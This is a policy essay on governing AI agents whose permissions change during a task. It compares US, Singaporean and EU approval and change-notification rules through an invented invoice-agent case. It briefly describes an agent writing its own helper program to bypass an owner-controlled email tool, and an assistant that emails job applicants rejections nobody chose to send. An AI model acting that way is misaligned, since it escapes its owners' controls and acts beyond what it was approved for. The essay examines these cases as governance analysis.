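# Can one approval govern an AI agent whose permissions change during a task?

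## What does a one-time approval cover, and what can change once an agent starts work?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, with limited human involvement in each step. A tool is a function or service the agent can call, such as a database query, an email sender or a payment interface. Definitions vary, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital and media regulator, IMDA, lists the usual features as some independent planning, deciding and acting over several steps towards a user's goal. In most current agents, a large language model picks each step. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that the model selects its actions, their order and their number only while the task is running. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can differ, and Kaptein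 et al. have seen runs ranging from a handful of steps to thousands.

Organisations usually approve an AI agent once. Before purchase or deployment, a reviewer reads a description of it and assigns a risk class, which stays in force until someone formally reopens it. This approach, called static classification, suits conventional software, where changes in risk are discrete and engineers can trace each one to the release that caused it, according to *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026). Reviewers can therefore wait for the next release before reassessing the risk.

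Access-control software often works similarly on a smaller scale, applying one policy for a whole session. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, warns that when a system checks entitlements only once, at start-up, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only at initial deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in its workflow and can alter contracts and approve payments. The agent's own permissions never change in this scenario, so a one-time approval can become unsafe even when permissions stay the same.

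### Capability, permission and authority

A capability is something a model or agent can do if given access. A model that can fill in a bank transfer correctly has that capability even if it isn't connected to a bank.

A permission is a right, recorded in a system, to perform an operation on a resource. For example, if the ledger's settings let the agent's account create draft entries, the agent has permission to create drafts. Often the agent must also present a credential, which is a key, token or password that lets its holder use a system.

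Authority is wider than permission. It covers everything an agent can bring about, directly or through the tools, credentials and other agents it can use. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice reads the file and sends Bob a copy of the text, Bob has authority to read the text without ever having had permission to read the file. Alan Karp gave a more everyday example in a mailing-list thread started by Nicol (2026, *Permity*). Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a home page, but any visitor can see its contents because the server displays them. Someone who checked only the permissions might think the file was a safe place for secrets.

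Writers outside this corner of computer security use these terms more loosely. IMDA uses both "authority" and "capabilities" to mean the range of actions an agent can take. An older security sense of "capability" is more confusing. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter may use a particular object. This ticket, or capability token, gives access to the program holding it, regardless of how able that program is.

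Least privilege is the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its current task needs. A card game needs only a window, some mouse clicks and perhaps a file for saved games. But Miller and Shapiro observe that on an ordinary operating system it runs with all of its user's authority, so it could read the user's email. They also note that the rule's classic wording doesn't specify whether to minimise permission or authority. The two readings give different results for Bob.

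### The invoice agent

Consider an invented case. A company approves an agent to read supplier invoices and write draft ledger entries, which an accountant then checks and posts. The invoices sit in a shared folder. The approval file lists three tools: a text-extraction service from an outside supplier, the ledger's drafting interface, and a cloud service for running large batches on a rented machine. The file also allows the agent to hand parts of a batch to a sub-agent, a second agent that the first one starts or calls and gives part of its task. The company assigns a risk class and the agent goes to work. During one task, five things happen:

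1. A user connects a mailbox so that the agent can look for a missing purchase order.
2. The supplier of the text-extraction tool changes what the tool does.
3. The agent finds a payments key in the shared folder.
4. The agent creates a cloud worker, a rented virtual machine whose default identity has administrator rights.
5. The agent starts a sub-agent and passes on its access.

Four of these changes are mid-task grants, in which a permission, credential, tool or sub-agent becomes usable after the task begins. The list also includes the supplier's change because it increases the agent's authority without a grant.

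The mailbox access is the easiest change to trace, because the user granted it deliberately and there is a standard way to request it. The Model Context Protocol is a common convention for connecting agents to tools, and its November revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), added "incremental scope consent", which lets a service request further access during use. The mail provider will probably have a record of the user's consent, but the company's approval file will not unless somebody copies it across. The file's description of the agent is also now false, because the agent can read and send mail. IMDA's rule of thumb for such grants is that users should not let an agent do more than they may do themselves. The user here followed it, since the mailbox is their own, but the rule limits the size of a grant without tying it to the risk class.

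Microsoft's July 2026 security guidance describes a slower version of the same drift. A team gives an agent a read-only role, the workflow expands to include fixing the problems the agent finds, and the team adds write access without rethinking the role. After an incident, the logs may show which tool ran but not who authorised the action or under what role.

The supplier can change its tool without anyone at the company being involved. Suppose the extraction service used to return only the text of an invoice and now also forwards a copy to another firm. The agent still has the same permission to call the service, but each call now discloses an invoice to that firm. Karp argues in the *Permity* thread that authority depends on how whatever is being called behaves, so it can change while permission stays the same. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* lists several ways an agent's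 risk can shift between releases, including changes to tool registries and third-party contracts and unannounced updates to the model itself.

Whether the buyer has any record of the supplier's change depends partly on the client, the program that runs the agent. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server can notify the client that its list of tools has changed, and the client should then fetch the list again. In a forum thread, *MCP*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that it did not act on the notice during a session, and that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, behaved the same way. The notice also covers only changes to the list, and a supplier can change what happens when a listed tool is used without changing its entry. The invoice agent's approved description, "uses a text-extraction service", would then still be true, but a reviewer who relied on it would be wrong about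 where the invoices go.

An employee left a payments key in the folder for an unrelated reason, and the agent found it because reading the folder was its job. Nobody decided to give the agent that key. It works much like a capability token, in that the payments service accepts whoever presents it. The folder's log, if there is one, may show one file read among thousands, and the payments service would log any use of the key under its proper owner's name. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the same difficulty with stolen keys, whose users look legitimate to audit and detection systems. The company's list of the permissions it granted is still accurate, but it leaves out the payments the agent can now make. If the key was in the folder before the approval, the agent could reach it from the first minute and the reviewer missed it. The reviewer could not have found it if someone saved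 it there during the task.

In the case of the cloud worker, the agent chose to create a machine, using a tool the company had approved, but somebody else, perhaps years earlier, chose or simply accepted the identity that new machines receive by default. Google Cloud's *Service accounts* describes a real example. When a customer creates a virtual machine through Google's console or command-line program, Google attaches a default service account (an account for software instead of a person) unless the customer names another or asks for none. Depending on the organisation's settings, that account may automatically hold the broad Editor role over the whole project. Google strongly recommends turning this automatic grant off, and it is off by default for organisations created after 3 May 2024. New machines also start with narrow access scopes, such as read-only storage, which limit many kinds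 of request, though not all. The administrator rights in the invoice example are therefore broader than Google's defaults.

The company's ordinary records would not show the difference. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, observe that the same authorised call can return either a machine with a read-only role for the task or a machine attached to a much broader identity. In their example, a task is allowed to spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only machine. The payment, amount, order and delivery receipt are all correct, but the machine arrives with an administrator credential. Someone has to check the provider's own data about the machine to discover this. The approval file's line about running batches on a rented machine remains true.

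The model often decides for itself when to start a sub-agent. Anthropic's Claude Code manual page, *Create custom subagents*, explains that the model bases this decision on a short description of each sub-agent. The sub-agent inherits most of the main conversation's tools unless someone restricts it. The transcript shows the delegation as a row with the sub-agent's name and a brief task description. However, the Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators of some systems cannot always see sub-agents and long chains of delegation, and it recommends expiry times and a recorded chain of grants.

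A sub-agent that receives only permissions its parent already holds doesn't expand the total set of permissions, but it does mean that a second agent holds them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) lists the spread of authority to further sub-agents "without attenuation" (without reducing it to fit the smaller job) among the failures that remain possible however well a model resists manipulation. The approval file allowed for a sub-agent with access to invoices and drafts, but the actual sub-agent also has a mailbox, a payments key and an administrator's identity, because its parent had acquired them before delegating.

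### Choosing a tool and gaining one

Much of what an agent decides during a task doesn't change its permissions. If the invoice agent skips the cloud service because today's batch is small, or extracts the text of ten invoices before drafting any entries, it is choosing from options the reviewer saw. The reviewer may not have expected the order of calls, but the agent's permissions are the same as before.

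Such choices can still cause harm. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that reads a database and then sends an external email. Its permissions allow both steps, but together they may leak data. Microsoft similarly notes that an agent connected to email, files, support tickets and a code repository can look low-risk when each connection is reviewed separately, but much riskier when all four are reviewed together. A careful reviewer could have seen those combinations in the original list, but could not have found the payments key by reviewing the invoice agent's tool list.

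It is sometimes hard to tell whether an agent has gained new authority or chosen to use authority it already had. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that can run code and writes itself a helper program for sending email, which bypasses the email tool its owners control. They count this as the agent altering its own capabilities. The agent's authority to send email, however, depends on the environment in which the code runs. If programs there could already send email, the agent had that authority from the start and the approved description omitted it. Otherwise, the helper will fail.

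Zhu and Wang count a call as an acquisition if it returns a new credential, account, machine or agent, even when the tool itself hasn't changed. They exclude ordinary tool installation unless it creates something of that kind. This definition is a little too narrow for a buyer, because a newly installed tool also lets the agent do something the reviewer never considered.

An agent can gain permissions during a task without anything having gone wrong. Least privilege limits an agent to the access its *present* task requires, and that changes as the work does. Microsoft recommends a minimal baseline role with narrow, temporary additions when a workflow requires them, so an agent that follows this advice gains and loses permissions by design. Its owner could keep the approved description accurate by granting every permission at the start, but the agent would then have a lot of access it seldom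 uses.

Miller and Shapiro call the arrangement of permissions in a system at one instant its "protection state". An approval file is at best a record of the protection state at the moment of approval, together with some assumptions about how the model and the tools behave. Parts of that record will go out of date harmlessly, as when someone renames the invoice folder. But if the parts the reviewer relied on change, the reasons for the decision no longer apply. Which parts must stay fixed for the approval to remain valid? EU law has its own test for when a changed system needs a fresh assessment. Risk can be classified by what the agent is able to do or by what it is permitted to access, and a third approach postpones part of the judgement until the agent is about to act.

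## How do buyers approve an AI system, and what makes them look at it again?

A buyer's approval usually starts with a written description of the intended use. Someone then assigns a risk tier, a security team examines the system, and lawyers settle the contract terms. The process ends with a signature and a review date. The US federal government publishes rules for each of these steps. Under its rules, one official approves the use of the AI, another approves the computer system it runs in, and a government-wide programme certifies the cloud product. If the owner of the invoice agent were a federal agency, it would have to follow these rules.

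### The use and its risk tier

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets the rules for describing and grading a use of AI. Its two main memoranda date from April 2025. M-25-21 covers using AI and replaced an earlier memo, M-24-10. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), covers buying AI. Both were still on the White House list of memoranda in July 2026.

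The agency first writes down what the AI is for and then decides whether that use is "high-impact". According to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards*, a use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Because the classification depends on the use, one office may have to treat a model as high-impact while another does not. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel agency advised in August 2026 that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category.

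For a high-impact use, an agency must also complete an impact assessment that includes a schedule for reassessment. The National Law Review lists human oversight and a route of appeal among the other requirements. The agency must stop or pause a high-impact use that does not meet these requirements. Agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year.

The invoice agent would probably get the lower tier, since an accountant checks every draft and a ledger entry rarely affects anyone's rights or safety. Finding the payments key would not change its tier, because its stated use would be the same and even a fraudulent payment might not affect anyone's rights or safety. OMB designed the tiers to protect people subject to government decisions, so they are a poor measure of the harm an agent can do to the agency's own finances.

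### The security review of a cloud product

Agencies seldom inspect a cloud product from scratch. FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, certifies a product once so that many agencies can rely on the result. Providers used to need permission for significant changes to a certified product. Since February 2026, FedRAMP has let them give notice instead (*Delivering Significant Change*, 2026).

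The current rules are in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), part of a consolidated rulebook launched in June. Since July, they have applied to providers seeking a first certification through 20x, FedRAMP's newer route. Other providers may adopt them now and must do so from January 2027, subject to grace periods. FedRAMP uses the definition of a significant change from NIST, the government's standards institute, which is a change "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture" of a system. Providers classify their own changes and keep records of those decisions for FedRAMP to inspect.

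A change that would move the product into a different certification class needs a new assessment. The next level down is a "transformative" change, which alters the product's risk profile or needs extensive new security work. One of FedRAMP's examples is a new AI feature that affects federal data differently from existing features, perhaps by bringing in another company's service. The provider must announce its initial plans for a transformative change at least 30 business days before starting, and its final plans at least 10 business days before. It must report that the change is finished within 5 business days, and report the results of its checks within 5 business days of completing them.

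"Adaptive" changes are smaller, and the provider only has to report them within 10 business days after finishing. Adding a model to an approved AI service is adaptive if it exposes no federal customer data to new services. Providers do not have to report "routine recurring" changes at all. FedRAMP's examples include adding computing capacity as demand rises, updating firewall rules, and generating or refreshing access tokens.

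Most providers in the trial of these rules emailed each notice to their agency customers and posted a copy. Agencies can then reconsider their own approvals, but the provider does not normally have to wait for them. FedRAMP can require a provider under a corrective action plan to get approval before making a change. In an emergency, a provider may make even a transformative change before sending the notices.

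### Contract terms

A contract can cover things that a product certification leaves out. M-25-22 directs agencies towards terms that require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features or components. For language models, a December 2025 memo, M-26-04, requires agencies to obtain documents such as model cards, evaluation scores and acceptable-use policies, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. The memo expires after two years. The documents it requires describe the model at the time of purchase, so an agency needs further terms to learn about later changes.

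The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of federal purchasing, has a new contract clause for language-model products, including agentic systems, that handle government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing regulations, so it already applies, with formal rulemaking to follow.

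*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the contractor has seven calendar days to report changes that materially increase bias in the output, weaken safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or make the output less truthful or the performance worse. The contractor must also tell the contracting officer within 72 hours about a material violation of the clause. The government may suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with performance problems.

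The seven-day duty mostly concerns how the model behaves. If a vendor removed a confirmation step before payments, the agency would have a good case that this weakened a guardrail. Connecting the agent to a mailbox greatly increases what it can reach but leaves the guardrails unchanged.

### Sign-off and the review date

Before the system goes live, a senior official has to accept the risk of running it. This decision, called an authorization to operate, is part of NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), the standard federal agencies follow for security and privacy risk. Staff categorise the system by the harm a failure could cause, select and install security controls, and have an assessor test them. The official then reads the results and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The decision covers risk to the organisation, individuals,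 other organisations and the country (NIST, 2021).

The official approves a system inside an authorization boundary, which is the set of components the official takes responsibility for. For the invoice agent, that would probably include the program that runs it, the shared folder and the connection to the ledger. The agency can bring in a cloud product through an "authorization to use". The software company Rise8, quoting the standard, describes this as accepting another organisation's existing approval package. The official can attach conditions and an end date, commonly about three years away.

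An agency can use ongoing authorization instead of setting a fixed end date. It monitors the system continuously, and the authorizing official reviews the evidence at set intervals and after particular events. Significant changes can also reopen an ordinary authorization. NIST's examples include a new operating system and changes to network services or to how the system processes information, if they are likely to affect security or privacy. The system's owner reports such changes to the official, and each agency sets its own timetable.

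Ongoing authorization comes closest of the federal instruments to following an agent as it works. It covers the whole system, and monitoring can in principle report a change within seconds, but the official learns only about what the agency has chosen to monitor. For example, a tool that scans servers for missing security patches will not detect a user giving an agent access to a mailbox.

| Instrument | Object of approval | Reportable changes | Recipient and deadline |
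|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memo M-25-21 | A use of AI | No general list of technical changes; agencies update their inventory of uses | The public, at least yearly |
| FedRAMP certification | A cloud product | Transformative and adaptive changes | Agency customers and other necessary parties: at least 30 business days before a transformative change starts, or within 10 after an adaptive change ends |
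| GSA contract clause | A product supplied under a contract | More bias, weaker guardrails or worse performance; material violations | The government: 7 calendar days for changes, 72 hours for violations |
| Authorization to operate | A system inside a boundary | Changes likely to affect security or privacy | The authorizing official, on the agency's timetable |

Under each of these instruments, an agency approves a use, a product or a system that contains the model, rather than the model alone. It may read a model card while deciding.

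### Would anyone have to report the invoice agent's changes?

The supplier's change to the text-extraction tool is the most likely to produce a notice. If the tool is part of a FedRAMP-certified product, sending invoices to another firm looks like a transformative change, and the agency should hear about it at least 30 business days in advance. The GSA clause may also apply. It lets service providers use government data only as needed to perform the contract, so an unnecessary copy could be a violation that the contractor must report within 72 hours. If the supplier is outside both schemes, the agency depends on any other notice terms it negotiated.

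Connecting the mailbox is harder to classify. If the product already had an email connector, the provider changes nothing when a user switches it on. But the agency's system now handles a new kind of information, which could be a significant change under its authorization to operate. Somebody would have to tell the system's owner, and the user may not know the authorization exists.

FedRAMP's categories could mislead an agency that applied them to its own systems in a case like the cloud worker. FedRAMP lists adding capacity as an example of a routine change. Its tests for a routine change are whether staff make it as part of their normal duties, whether it seriously disrupts the service and whether it needs an executive's approval. Adding a machine with administrator rights could pass all three, because none of them covers the identity the machine runs under.

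The payments key doesn't fit any category of change, because nobody deliberately changed the product or the system. The right response is to treat the key as a vulnerability or an incident and cancel it. Security staff would probably do that, but only if they noticed the key. The sub-agent would also go unnoticed if it ran on the same product and model as its parent, whatever access it had inherited.

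Timing would be a problem even if every change were reportable. FedRAMP wrote its rules for cloud companies that plan their releases, and the periods are reasonable for them. But an agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs access to a mailbox, then gain and use that access within a minute. It cannot give thirty business days' notice, so the agency would have to decide beforehand which additions it will accept.

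### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore's regulator IMDA asks buyers to make some of these decisions in advance in its voluntary 2026 framework, which it wrote specifically for agents. Before deployment, an organisation should consider how complex the task is, how much error it can tolerate, how much autonomy the agent has, what sensitive data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can write as well as read, and whether its actions are reversible. The organisation should then limit the agent's tools and access, give it a traceable identity, and decide when a human must approve an action, such as when the action is high-stakes or irreversible.

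IMDA also recommends testing whether the agent finishes the task, calls tools correctly and follows the organisation's policies. After deployment, the organisation should expand use gradually, starting with fewer users, tools or connected systems. It should log what the agent does, set thresholds for alerts and be ready to stop the agent. IMDA asks for regular checks that human oversight still works, because people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them.

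Assessing these factors would reveal changes that OMB's tier doesn't reflect. Write access to a mailbox and a payments key both raise the risk under IMDA's approach, even though the agent's purpose is the same. The human approval points could also stop a payment before it leaves the bank. But IMDA lets the buyer decide how much new access should reopen the original assessment, and it sets no deadline for reporting a change. A company could follow the framework carefully and still have no rule for an agent that uses a mailbox one minute after being connected to it.

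### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to a medical device when it approves the device. Makers of devices that use AI often want to retrain their models after the devices go on sale. Ordinarily, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission to the FDA. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

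The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, divides the plan into three parts. The first describes the modifications, which should be limited in number and specific enough to test. The manufacturer must state whether it will make them automatically or by hand and whether every site will receive the same version. The second part is the protocol for making and testing the modifications. It covers the data, the retraining method, the performance tests and their pass marks, and the procedure for releasing updates and telling users. The third part assesses the benefits and risks of each modification and of all of them together.

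For example, a manufacturer of software that flags suspected bleeding on head scans might expect to retrain it for a new make of scanner. In the plan, the manufacturer describes that change, promises to test the new version on scans kept out of the training data, and sets a minimum share of bleeds that the software must detect. If the retrained version passes, the manufacturer documents the results and releases it without an FDA review of that update. If it fails, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

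The plan would not allow the manufacturer to have the device start flagging tumours, because that changes its intended use. The manufacturer also couldn't lower the pass mark so that a weak update passes. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission, and a modification outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules.

The plan creates an approval envelope, the range of changes assessed in the original approval and allowed without a new review. EU law also makes an exception for some changes that a provider planned in advance. An agency's envelope for the invoice agent might allow read-only access to one purchasing mailbox for an hour, up to two cloud workers with a named low-privilege identity, and sub-agents that can read invoices but cannot use email. The agency could test the agent with all of these connected before signing the approval.

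Testing beforehand would make the FDA's method fast enough for an agent. A manufacturer may need weeks to retrain and test a model, and an agent's owner can't do that in the middle of a task. But if the owner has already tested the agent with the mailbox, software only has to check that the access offered matches the access in the plan. That takes moments if the software can read the exact terms of the grant. The FDA's guidance already allows for automatic updates and updates that differ between sites, so the method doesn't depend on people meeting to release every change.

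The number of possible combinations limits this. Ten optional additions allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sets of access. Order adds more cases, because an agent that gets access to a database before an email account may behave differently from one that gets them in reverse. The FDA keeps the problem small by accepting only a limited number of specific modifications. A buyer could do the same, or forbid dangerous combinations such as payments together with outside email, but each restriction removes some of the flexibility that made the agent attractive.

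Another difference is that a device manufacturer decides when to retrain its model and what to release, while the owner of the invoice agent doesn't control the text-extraction supplier. At best, the owner can get a contract that requires a fixed version of the tool or advance notice of changes.

Nobody could have listed the payments key as a planned modification, so it would have to come under a general prohibition, such as a rule in the envelope that the agent may use only the credentials listed there. The payments service would still accept the key, so the agency would also need a technical check that stops the agent from using it.

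## When does EU law treat a changed agent as a new system?

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when somebody makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system. The test compares the changed system with what the original assessment covered, so EU law has its own version of an approval envelope. But this requirement applies only to systems that are already high-risk, which the Act identifies mainly by their purpose, and an agent's purpose can stay the same even when it gains a lot of access.

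The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or pays someone else to, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. Before supplying a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For some systems, an outside body must do the assessment.

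### Classification by purpose

Article 6 can classify an AI system as high-risk in two ways. The first applies if the system is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU safety law requires an outside body to assess, such as many medical devices. The second applies if the system's intended purpose matches a use listed in Annex III. The annex lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It includes ranking job applicants but not drafting ledger entries.

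The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. It is the "only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under Annex III, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Human review of the output does not change the purpose, so it does not by itself lower the class. Tools and permissions do not decide the class either. An agent that ranks job applicants is on the list even if it can only read the CVs it receives. Giving the invoice agent an administrator's identity would not put it on the list.

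Tools can still matter indirectly, because the European Commission expects the provider's description to cover what the system can do. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's purpose will include them, particularly where its functions make those uses feasible and foreseeable. A clause in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses won't help a provider whose advertisements show the system screening job applicants.

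Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that does only minor work. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has finished, checks for patterns in past decisions, and preparation for an assessment. It never covers a system that profiles people. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but a regulator can overrule that decision.

*AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) includes accounting agents in its list of common agents and gives creditworthiness assessment as their nearest entry in Annex III. If the company started using the invoice agent to decide which suppliers may buy on credit, assessing companies from their accounts would fall outside Annex III. Sole traders count as natural persons, but the Commission's draft excludes systems that score such a business on business data alone. The agent would probably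 become high-risk if the company used it to judge sole traders from their personal finances. Gaining access to a mailbox that contains bank statements would not make it high-risk.

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions cover them, but calls the Commission's views on agents "only preliminary". It also says that tool use can be a factor in deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. That classification applies to the model, and the agent built on it falls under different rules.

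### What is in force, and what is still a draft

The European Commission published its draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026 and was due to close the consultation on 23 July, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. No final version appears to have come out by early December. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt one by the end of the year, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* found no formal timetable. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

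Separate guidelines on substantial modification are further behind. A list on IPEX, a site where EU parliaments exchange documents, shows them as in preparation, and the Commission does not seem to have published a draft. Providers therefore have over a hundred pages of official examples on how to classify a system, but almost no official guidance on which changes require a new assessment.

They also have more time than they expected. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were late. This amendment, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated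 products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Systems already on the market get further relief. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a provider that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends in August 2030 at the latest (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore operate for years without a conformity assessment, leaving no original assessment to compare it with.

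### The test for a substantial modification

Article 3(23) covers changes made after a system reaches the market or enters service. Such a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system then counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment.

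The idea comes from EU product law. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, traces it to the Commission's Blue Guide of 2022, a handbook on product rules. Under the Blue Guide, a modified product counts as new if it meets three conditions:

1. Its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
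2. The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased.
3. Someone makes the product available or puts it into service.

For example, fitting a much faster motor to a bench saw could make it a new product if the old guard can't contain the blade. Replacing a worn motor with an identical one is maintenance. The Blue Guide treats software updates as maintenance too, provided they don't affect compliance. When a product needs reassessing, the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on parts the change didn't affect.

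Article 3(23) is broader in one respect, because it has no separate condition about risk. An unforeseen change of purpose counts as a substantial modification even if the new use is no more dangerous than the old one. CERRE notes that a substantial modification could even take a system out of the high-risk class.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the initial assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. This works much like the FDA's change control plan. Connecting a tool isn't learning, so the exception doesn't obviously apply to it. The provider could still rely on Article 3(23) by showing that it foresaw the tool in its initial assessment.

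### Who has to do the new assessment

Under Article 25(1), anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts their own name on it becomes its provider. So does anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A business that bought an agent as a deployer can therefore take on a provider's duties by changing it.

The original provider must then cooperate with the new one, including by giving it the information and technical access it reasonably needs. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE notes that the Act does not appear to require the person making the change to tell the original provider. A provider with thousands of customers may therefore not know that one of them has taken over its legal role.

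### A recruitment tool with new functions

Most of the difficulty is in applying the test, which CERRE illustrates with several invented cases. In one, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses it to assess existing employees for promotion, feeding it attendance records and performance reviews, kinds of data the vendor never used to train or validate it. The department also adds a function that analyses applicants' videos and recommends who would suit the job.

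CERRE concludes that the retailer's change is probably a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate it. Annex III lists promotion and recruitment as different uses, so the system's purpose is no longer the one that was assessed. The new data and the video function may also affect accuracy and bias. The retailer would become the provider of the modified system.

The answer is less clear when the retailer makes smaller changes. It might use the system for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones, or retrain it every year on the latest applications. It might also adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page. Changing those settings affects who gets interviews, even though the code and training data stay the same.

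The vendor might also replace the underlying language model with a newer version that makes noticeably different predictions, while keeping everything else about the product, including its purpose, the same. CERRE thinks whether this creates a new system depends on whether the vendor anticipated such a replacement in its initial assessment or can use the exception for continued learning. A replacement isn't learning in the ordinary sense, so the vendor would be safer relying on its initial assessment. Writing only "We may update the model" there would be weak evidence that the vendor assessed the change, while committing to rerun specified accuracy and bias tests, with minimum scores, would be much stronger evidence.

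### A chain of hospital systems

CERRE's hospital case involves four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate when it suggests doses of anaesthetic. After surgery, System C monitors the patient and raises the alarm sooner for patients System A rated high-risk. System D uses System C's predictions to help allocate beds.

System A's vendor then recalibrates it on newer and more extensive patient data. The update makes System A more accurate for elderly patients and falls within a change plan that the vendor declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification of System A. But a given score now corresponds to a different group of patients. System C's vendor tested it with the old scores, so System C may now miss patients who are getting worse, even though nobody has changed it.

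The European Commission's draft partly addresses this problem by classifying several AI systems as one when they work together and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The same applies to agents that coordinate through linked actions serving an intended high-risk purpose. A provider therefore could not avoid high-risk classification by splitting a recruitment agent into modules. For example, a sub-agent that only extracts text from CVs could not claim the exemption for narrow procedural tasks if its output fed into a ranking. A component that is genuinely separate and does not influence the decision could still qualify.

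The draft's rule helps less with the hospital. The draft sets it out for Annex III uses, while the hospital's clinical systems are high-risk mainly because they are medical devices. Even if the same reasoning applied to them, it would settle only the combination's risk class, not whether System A's vendor, System C's vendor or the hospital must test the four systems together after an update. A company that assembles an agent from several suppliers' parts would have the same problem.

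### An assistant that drifts into recruitment

A general assistant is an even harder case because it may never have had a conformity assessment. If a company uses one to build a recruiting tool that filters CVs and returns a ranked shortlist, the company has changed the assistant's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1), even if it hasn't altered the assistant itself.

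But suppose the company simply gives the assistant to all its staff. People in human resources rank candidates themselves, but they ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask for tables comparing candidates' skills and degrees. CERRE finds it unclear whether this makes the company a provider. If it does, many employers will become providers without intending to.

Now the assistant's supplier adds planning and external tools. A manager asks the assistant to "help fill the vacancy by Friday", and it finds the applications, ranks them and emails rejections to the lowest ten. Nobody at the company chose to deploy a recruitment system. CERRE considers Article 25(1) poorly suited to cases like this, where a system's own behaviour determines its effective purpose.

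The Commission's draft suggests a partial answer, which depends on how the supplier described the product, even though the applicants receive the same rejections either way. If the supplier sold the assistant for every kind of office work without consistently excluding recruitment, the assistant's intended purpose may have included recruitment. In that case, it was high-risk from the start, and the supplier should have assessed it as such. If the supplier clearly excluded recruitment in both its advertising and its contract, the manager's request falls outside the intended purpose. The company may have changed that purpose by letting staff use the assistant this way, but it is hard to say when.

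### Behaviour that drifts

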